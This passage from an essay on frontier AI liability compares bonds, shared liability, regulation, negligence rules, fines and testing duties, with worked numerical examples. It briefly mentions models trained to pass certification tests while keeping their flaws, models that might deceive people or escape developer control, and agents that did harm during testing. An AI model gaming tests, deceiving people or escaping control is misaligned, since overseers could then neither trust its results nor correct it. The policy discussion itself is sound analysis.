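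A $50 billion bond can do much more to enforce a certificate than to punish an accident. If deploying without a certificate always costs the full $50 billion, rivals won't do it until the system is worth about $67 billion. For a system worth $50 billion, going first without a certificate is $35 billion better than following if there is no penalty. Losing the bond makes it $15 billion worse, whereas under Tan's formula it would still be $30 billion better.

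How well the bond works then depends on how reliable the certificate is. Tan argues that the same flaw in a system could cause either a survivable disaster or an existential one, so certification would reduce both risks. That is true if the tests detect the flaw, but a developer might train its model to pass the tests without removing the flaw. Tan also accepts that certification requires a way to verify what developers are doing, and that a leading developer may still be willing to forfeit the bond for total dominance.

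The model has two identical rivals, both indifferent to risk, and both have to post the bond. If only one does, the other still gains by going first at $11 billion. This is a serious problem for Tan's main example, the United States and China, because no regulator has authority over both. The problem is easier to solve for two American companies.

### Making rivals pay for each other

Kysar mentions a plan in which a pool financed by the whole industry would eventually replace the first bonds. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that frontier developers share the largest losses from the start. If one caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the others would have to pay the rest.

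Friedman bases the proposal on insurance guaranty funds. When an American insurer goes bankrupt, other insurers in the same state pay its customers' claims, up to a limit. They normally contribute in proportion to the premiums they collect. Friedman would instead set each AI developer's share according to the developer's risk, using measures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The federal agency that insures bank deposits also charges banks according to their risk.

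Suppose five developers could each pay $100 billion. If one of them caused $125 billion of damage, about as much as Hurricane Katrina did, it would pay $100 billion and its four rivals would together pay the other $25 billion, so victims would recover everything. Friedman also cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. All five developers together could pay about 3% of that.

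The effect on deterrence is less direct. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a precaution would halve that chance, reducing expected harm by $5 billion. The table shows who gains from that reduction, assuming the developers pay whatever they can.

| | Ordinary liability | Shared residual liability |
|---|---|---|
| The developer taking the precaution | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
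| Its four rivals together | Nothing | $2 billion |
| Victims | $4.5 billion | $2.5 billion |

The developer has no more reason to take the precaution than before, because it already stood to lose everything it had. The proposal prevents harm only if the rivals, who now have $2 billion at stake, can persuade or force the developer to act.

### Would rivals police one another?

Friedman expects rivals that share liability to try to reduce one another's risks. They could share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in models, agree on safety practices and outside audits, or set up a mutual insurer that offers more cover to members with better safeguards. Many of the largest American law firms already insure each other this way, although they compete for clients.

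But each developer would prefer the others to pay for the policing. If an inspection programme costs $0.8 billion and leads to the precaution in the example, it saves the four rivals $2 billion together but only $0.5 billion each, so none of them will pay for it alone. Four companies could probably agree to split the cost, which would be harder for forty. They would also need a right to inspect, since a developer has good reasons to keep a rival's engineers away from its unreleased models.

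The record of guaranty funds themselves is not very encouraging. *Guaranty Funds and Risk-Taking* (Lee, Mayers and Smith, 1997) compared insurers before and after states created the funds and found that those owned by shareholders held riskier investments afterwards. This suggests that the funds encouraged risk more than they encouraged insurers to watch each other. AI developers would have more at stake than most insurers, and Friedman's risk-based shares might help. However, computing power and revenue measure a developer's size better than its care, so a developer that doubled its spending on safety might owe the same share.

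Friedman limits moral hazard by making the developer that caused the harm pay until it has nothing left. He also considers having its rivals start paying earlier, because a bankrupt developer's staff and technology could end up with a foreign competitor. If rivals started paying after the first $50 billion, the precaution in the example would save the responsible developer only $0.25 billion, half as much as before. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans that the responsible developer must repay.

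Shared liability may also counteract the effect of a bond in a race. In Tan's model, a payment slows the leader only if the follower doesn't have to make it too. If the leader would owe $100 billion after causing a catastrophe, and the chance of one is 10%, the advantage of going first falls from $35 billion to $25 billion. If the follower would owe the same amount for the leader's catastrophe, the advantage returns to $35 billion. Sharing the cost gives both companies a stronger reason to agree beforehand not to race, but if they don't agree, it makes coming second worse.

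### Collusion, newcomers and outsiders

Developers that meet to discuss safety could also agree to release models less often or charge more for them. They would want to delay even a rival's safe release, because they would keep more customers. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would survive an antitrust challenge, but suggests that Congress exempt them to remove any doubt. The exemption would need to be narrow. It might cover an agreement to test every model for a month, but not discussions of prices, which such an agreement doesn't require.

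A new developer would take on a share of its rivals' risks as soon as it joined. With a 1% share of a $900 billion shortfall, it would owe $9 billion, which could bankrupt a start-up that had done nothing wrong. Investors might refuse to fund it, or it might keep its models just below the size at which membership became compulsory. Splitting $900 billion among four established developers worth $100 billion each would bankrupt them all too. Congress could cap each developer's payment, as it caps the retrospective premiums that reactor operators owe, but victims would then recover less and rivals would have less reason to watch each other.

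Developers abroad may have no American assets for a court to collect. If the scheme left them out, they would avoid costs that their American rivals had to bear. If it covered harm they caused, American companies would have to pay for the mistakes of developers they couldn't inspect. An American developer that publishes its model's weights creates a similar problem. Its rivals could audit the model before release, but strangers could later remove the safeguards, and no member of the scheme could withdraw the copies. A developer that gave its model away might also have little revenue from AI, so a formula based partly on revenue could give it one of the smallest shares.

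## Would different liability rules, or regulation, deter more?

A government that can require bonds or insurance could also tell developers directly which tests to run and which precautions to take. Liability depends on a victim suing after an injury, while safety regulation applies whether or not anyone gets hurt. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) names four factors that determine which controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

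### Applying Shavell's tests to frontier AI

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which is an advantage when the company understands the risk better than officials do. A frontier developer knows its own models better than any official, and van der Merwe and colleagues warn that regulators may not keep up with the technology. But Ramakrishnan points out that even the developers don't yet understand some of the worst risks. Officials might also struggle to find independent advice. Many leading testing organisations are staffed largely by the developers' former employees, who probably still own shares in those companies, and the organisations need the developers' permission to study unreleased models. Courts that depend on expert witnesses have the same problem.

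A company's inability to pay damages is a reason to prefer regulation, at least for catastrophes. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer already facing ruin may take bigger risks. Suppose a company worth $100 billion expects a court to make it pay $150 billion, and a hurried release is equally likely to earn it $80 billion or cause another $80 billion of harm. If the release succeeds, shareholders keep $30 billion. If it fails, they get nothing, just as they would have without the release.

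Regulation also does better when victims wouldn't sue. In an example from van der Merwe and colleagues, a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, and the victim never learns that AI was involved. An inspector wouldn't need to find a victim to check whether a model helps with such thefts.

Negligence liability is usually cheaper to enforce than regulation because a court examines a company's conduct only if harm occurs, as Shavell shows in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. Suppose 10,000 companies each build a product on an AI model and 50 of the products hurt someone. Inspecting every product at $1 million each would cost $10 billion, while 50 lawsuits at $5 million each would cost $250 million. The saving hardly matters for frontier models because there are so few of them. Even if developers released 50 a year, inspecting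 them all at the same price would cost only $50 million.

So liability is better suited to ordinary injuries with an identifiable victim, and regulation to harm that is catastrophic or diffuse. One company's model can cause all these kinds of harm, which is a reason to use both.

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, argues that a regulator doesn't know exactly how risky each company is, so a single rule will be too strict for some and too lax for others. Liability adjusts to each company's risk, but companies may escape suits or be unable to pay.

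Suppose two developers are about to release models, and the regulator can't tell which is riskier. Basic tests cost $10 million and full tests cost $30 million. The safer model would do $30 million of expected harm without tests, $10 million after basic tests and $5 million after full tests. For the riskier model, the figures are $300 million, $150 million and $50 million. Under strict liability with a 30% chance of having to pay, the results are:

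| Policy | Safer model gets | Riskier model gets | Cost of tests plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | No tests | Full tests | $110 million |
| Basic tests required, no liability | Basic tests | Basic tests | $180 million |
| Full tests required, no liability | Full tests | Full tests | $115 million |
| Basic tests required, plus liability | Basic tests | Full tests | $100 million |

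A rule requiring basic tests makes the safer developer run them, and the threat of a lawsuit makes the riskier developer do more than the rule requires.

The race between companies adds to the case for regulation, though Shavell's tests leave it out. In the earlier example, a month's delay cost a company $1 billion, including $0.8 billion from customers lost to rivals. If a rule makes every rival wait too, including foreign ones, the company loses only about $0.2 billion.

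Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they had to pick one, but they would rather keep liability too, because an industry can influence one agency more easily than courts in fifty states. Breaking a safety rule is also strong evidence of negligence, so regulation raises *q* for companies that ignore it. Following the rules usually isn't a complete defence.

### Which liability rule would make developers more careful?

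Courts or legislatures could also strengthen liability by changing what a victim has to prove. Weil would apply the strict liability rule for abnormally dangerous activities, under which a victim doesn't have to prove negligence. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous by considering the size of the risk, how far care can reduce it, and how useful and how common the activity is. Courts typically don't hold manufacturers liable under this rule for dangerous objects that have left their possession. A court might therefore apply it to a model that escapes during testing, but not to one the developer has released for anyone to download.

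Weil argues that negligence law can't deal with behaviour that nobody knows how to prevent, because a court couldn't name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to prevent. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions. Still, negligence is harder to show when a developer releases a useful model a month too soon than when a company sells a drug that nobody should take.

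Ramakrishnan proposes a *malfunction rule* within negligence. If a model encouraged a user to commit suicide, for example, a jury could treat that behaviour alone as enough evidence of carelessness to rule against the developer. Courts could define a malfunction as behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or as a breach of people's clear expectations of safety. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had been careful. Unlike product liability, the rule would also cover models that do harm before a company sells them, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

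The rule would make cases cheaper for plaintiffs to bring, which would raise settlements. In the earlier example of a $10 million claim, the two sides should settle for between $3 million and $5 million. If the rule raised the plaintiff's chance of winning from 40% to 50% and halved the plaintiff's costs, the range would become $4.5 million to $6 million.

Plaintiffs who don't have to prove carelessness may not look for evidence of it, and then the public won't learn how the company made its decisions. Ramakrishnan thinks the prospect of punitive damages will keep them looking. The complaint over Adam Raine's death, for instance, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a rival Google model. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

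The table uses the earlier example of a product with a 10% chance of causing $50 million of harm and a $2 million precaution that would halve the risk. The chances of paying are only assumptions.

| Rule | Chance of paying for harm | Total cost without precaution | Total cost with precaution | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 30% if careless | $1.5 million | $2 million | Skip it |
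| Negligence with the malfunction rule | 50% if careless | $2.5 million | $2 million | Take it |
| Strict liability | 70% in every case | $3.5 million | $3.75 million | Skip it |

The malfunction rule works better here because a careful company owes nothing. This advantage depends on juries recognising care. If they held a careful company liable one time in five, the precaution would no longer save it money. Under strict liability, even a careful company would pay $1.75 million, which might stop a release that isn't worth the risk.

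A *safe harbour* protects companies from suit if they meet a set standard, which removes the risk of a jury's mistake. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, the policy writer Dean Ball suggests two versions. In one, developers could get immunity or firm limits on liability by accepting a regulator, either a government agency or a private body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. In the other, an industry or standards body could set best practices, and any company that followed them would be protected.

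If the standard required the $2 million precaution, a company facing the malfunction rule would comply, but one facing ordinary negligence would still find it cheaper to skip the precaution and risk a lawsuit. A voluntary safe harbour therefore works only if companies outside it face a credible threat of liability. It also gives companies no reason to exceed the standard. This is a bigger problem for AI than for mature products, because a test that was adequate in January may miss what a model can do by June. And if several private bodies compete to certify developers, the least demanding may attract the most customers.

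### The case against expanding liability

Ball observes that many of America's most innovative technologies have faced limited liability, including COVID vaccines, rocket launches and internet services. Software has also largely escaped liability, because developers disclaim responsibility in their terms of service and most tort law concerns physical harm. Ball fears that widespread lawsuits could halt the growth software has created.

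These examples don't show how much of the innovation came from limited liability. Vaccines and rocket launches, unlike AI models, also need federal approval, so the companies involved had already given up some freedom to move fast when they received protection.

A stronger argument against strict liability is that developers can't charge for some of the benefits their models provide. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a freely available model that helps some criminals attack computers but helps more people defend them. If it does $100 million of harm and prevents $300 million, society gains $200 million. Under strict liability, the developer could owe $100 million and would receive nothing for the attacks it prevented. A negligence court could weigh those benefits against the harm, although it might still do so incorrectly.

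Ball thinks leaving the law alone would be the riskiest course for developers, because judges could impose strict liability without any vote by a legislature. Besides the safe harbours, he suggests that AI systems could negotiate contracts dividing the risk of each use between the developer and its business customer, with a shield against tort suits for developers that take part. A florist might get generous cover and a hospital less. The contracts could promise payments to bystanders, but bystanders wouldn't take part in negotiating the amount. Ball accepts that the contracts wouldn't deal with catastrophes, and that liability also deters those only weakly, because managers tend not to think about such extreme losses.

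### Which way is the law moving?

The European Union is making it easier to sue over AI. Its rules have let consumers claim compensation for defective products since 1985, and it updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. If a company refuses to obey a court order to disclose evidence, the court will presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

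A company can also be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply a security update, while it still controls the software, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Under the directive, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries the agent causes but not for money the agent loses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The rules may take effect at different times in different countries, because each country has to write them into its own law. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament.

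The Commission withdrew a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in 2025. It would have helped victims prove negligence, including in some cases that the product rules don't cover. Recent misbehaviour by AI agents has renewed interest in the idea, especially for harm done during testing. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left. Parliament is divided over whether to fill them. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that even the parties that usually support the Commission's president disagree.

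Most of the American measures Ramakrishnan lists would extend liability. One California law stops defendants from arguing that an AI system acted on its own, and another lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Bills in Michigan and Florida proposed similar rights for children. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue developers, based on product liability.

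Other bills would limit liability, as Florida's failed bill on self-driving systems would have done. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, as long as the developers publish information about how the systems work. If Congress doesn't pass the federal bills before its session ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

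### Is the maximum fine larger than the value of speed?

A regulator can fine a company before anyone is harmed. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web.

For a developer with $60 billion of turnover, the maximum fine is $1.8 billion. That is more than the $1 billion gained by releasing a month early in the worked example, but the company would still release early if it put the chance of the full fine below about 56%. If a month is worth 1% of a $1.5 trillion company, or $15 billion, even a guaranteed maximum fine would be too small to deter early release. Turnover would have to reach $500 billion for the maximum fine to match that gain.

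Fast growth weakens the threat further, because the Commission bases the maximum fine on the previous year's turnover. If a developer's turnover rises from $10 billion one year to $60 billion the next, the maximum fine that second year is $300 million, even though investors have already raised the developer's valuation.

The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, much as California could suspend Cruise's permits. This power may deter companies more than the fine does, because the penalty grows with the value of speed. When customers move quickly to rivals, a company loses more business for each month it is out of the market.

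American fines have sometimes been small relative to the harm. In 2014, General Motors paid $35 million, the maximum fine, for failing to report a faulty ignition switch that had caused 13 documented deaths (Viscusi, 2015, *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*). The US Department of Transportation then valued preventing one death at $9.1 million, which comes to about $118 million for 13 deaths.

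### Does the fear of lawsuits stop companies from looking for danger?

Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages developers from investigating and revealing risks. A safety test may help a company show that it was careful, but it may also show that the model caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger, which could lead to punitive damages. Makers of chemicals and cars have the same incentive not to investigate, but their regulators can demand tests and reports. AI regulation is weaker, and society depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do.

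The law on causation can even favour releasing a model for download, which is riskier than offering it only through the developer's own service. If criminals use the service, its logs may record what they did. If they download the model instead, victims will find it harder to prove which model was used. A court applying negligence law could find that publishing the model was careless, which would partly offset the developer's advantage.

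Public warnings can also become evidence, as they did in the nonprofits' suit against five developers. VandeHei and Allen expect companies' lawyers to urge executives to be less candid. Developers who are sued will answer that they warned the public and worked to reduce the danger. A jury may accept that defense from a company that delayed a release after its own warning, but probably not from one that went ahead without changing its plans.

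Viscusi thinks the fear of juries helped make GM stop studying safety systematically. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered the company to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after people suffered severe burns in a Chevrolet Malibu. GM had estimated that a safer fuel tank would cost $8.59 a car and that the lives it saved would be worth no more than $2.40 a car. Fifteen years later, a 315-page report that GM commissioned on the ignition switch mentioned no such study. GM had also told officials to avoid the word "defect".

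But GM's calculation was badly wrong because it valued a life at about $200,000, when economists were using around $7 million by the time of the trial. At $7 million, the benefit of moving the tank was $77 a car, so GM should have moved it. The jury may have been punishing the company for setting the value of a life too low, rather than for making a calculation at all.

### Do jurors punish companies for weighing safety against cost?

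Viscusi tested this with 489 people eligible for jury service in a first study and 206 more in a sequel. They read about a company that had decided not to spend $40 million, or $400 a car, on a safer electrical system that would have prevented ten deaths. Courts had already awarded $800,000 in compensatory damages, and the company had since changed its design. The participants then read standard instructions and said whether they would award punitive damages, and how much.

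| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison of cost and safety | 85% | $1 million |
| Compared them, valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Compared them, valuing a life at $3 million, as the regulator did | No fewer | $10 million |
| An engineer compared them, but the company ignored the study | 89% | $3 million |
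| Compared them, and explained how similar studies had made its cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

The safer system cost $4 million for each life saved, so by the regulator's standard at the time, the company was right not to install it. Yet making a careful comparison of costs and benefits, rather than none, raised the median award tenfold. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated the company's $3 million figure as a starting point that the punishment had to exceed.

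If the families of all ten victims sued and each received the median award plus $800,000, a company that had made no comparison would pay $18 million, while one that had used the regulator's figure in its comparison would pay $108 million. Installing the safer system would have cost $40 million, so the least expensive choice was to leave the cars unsafe and not make the comparison.

MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepts the result but questions what it means. Experiments like this can show that a bias exists, but they can't measure how large it would be in a real trial. Viscusi suspected hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. MacCoun points out that every participant knew the outcome, so hindsight bias can't easily explain why some awards were higher than others. The participants may have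 thought it wrong to weigh lives against money. If so, replacing juries with judges might protect companies only by ignoring what the public considers wrong.

In every version, the company also left the danger in place, so the experiments are little evidence of how jurors would treat a developer that tested a model, found a fault and fixed it. They do suggest that a developer has reason to fear writing down why it didn't delay a month to fix a known fault.

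### Making it costly not to look

Governments could require tests and disclosure, stop plaintiffs from using the results, or penalise companies that don't test. These policies have different effects. Suppose a developer suspects that its model has a fault with an expected harm of $80 million. A $5 million test would confirm the fault and a $30 million fix would remove it. The developer has a 25% chance of having to pay for any harm if it never tested, but a 75% chance if victims can show that it knew about the fault.

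| Policy | Don't test | Test but don't fix | Test and fix | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $20 million | $65 million | $35 million | Don't test |
| All test results kept out of court | $20 million | $25 million | $35 million | Don't test |
| Testing compulsory | Not allowed | $65 million | $35 million | Test and fix |
| Damages doubled for not testing | $40 million | $65 million | $35 million | Test and fix |

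Compulsory testing works here because the developer can no longer choose not to look for faults, and the threat of a lawsuit then makes it act on what it finds. If the law required the test but kept every result out of court, the developer would run the test and leave any fault unfixed.

Laws in California and New York move towards compulsory disclosure by requiring frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report certain incidents. But a company can't report a danger it never looked for, so these laws do less than a duty to run particular tests would.

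Viscusi proposes a narrower protection than the one in the table. Plaintiffs couldn't use a company's study if it followed the government's method, used the government's value for a life, and found that a precaution wasn't worth its cost. They could still use a study that favoured a precaution the company refused to take. This is better than protecting everything, since DuPont's victims would have had a much weaker case without the company's own documents. But the rule would be hard to apply to frontier AI, because no government has an agreed method for estimating the chance that a model will deceive people or escape its developer's control.

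The law could instead protect what a company tells a safety investigator. American law already bars plaintiffs from using a National Transportation Safety Board accident report as evidence in a suit for damages, although they can prove the same facts in other ways. A similar rule for AI incidents would let developers learn from each other's failures without blocking victims' claims.

Ramakrishnan suggests that developers that lose a lawsuit should pay extra damages if they hadn't taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or hadn't hired credible independent investigators. A developer could also owe more if it caused a catastrophe after leaving out a precaution that a comparable rival used. That would make it riskier to save time by skipping a test that others run. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable for not having hired outside investigators, which would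 put their own money at risk even though they couldn't pay for all the harm.

All these penalties depend on a victim suing and winning. In the table, doubling damages works only because the untested developer has a 25% chance of paying. If diffuse harm lowered that chance to 10%, not testing would cost $16 million even with doubled damages, and the developer would again prefer not to test. Ramakrishnan therefore wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks, and to give officials or independent experts the power to check, before anyone is hurt, that they have done so.
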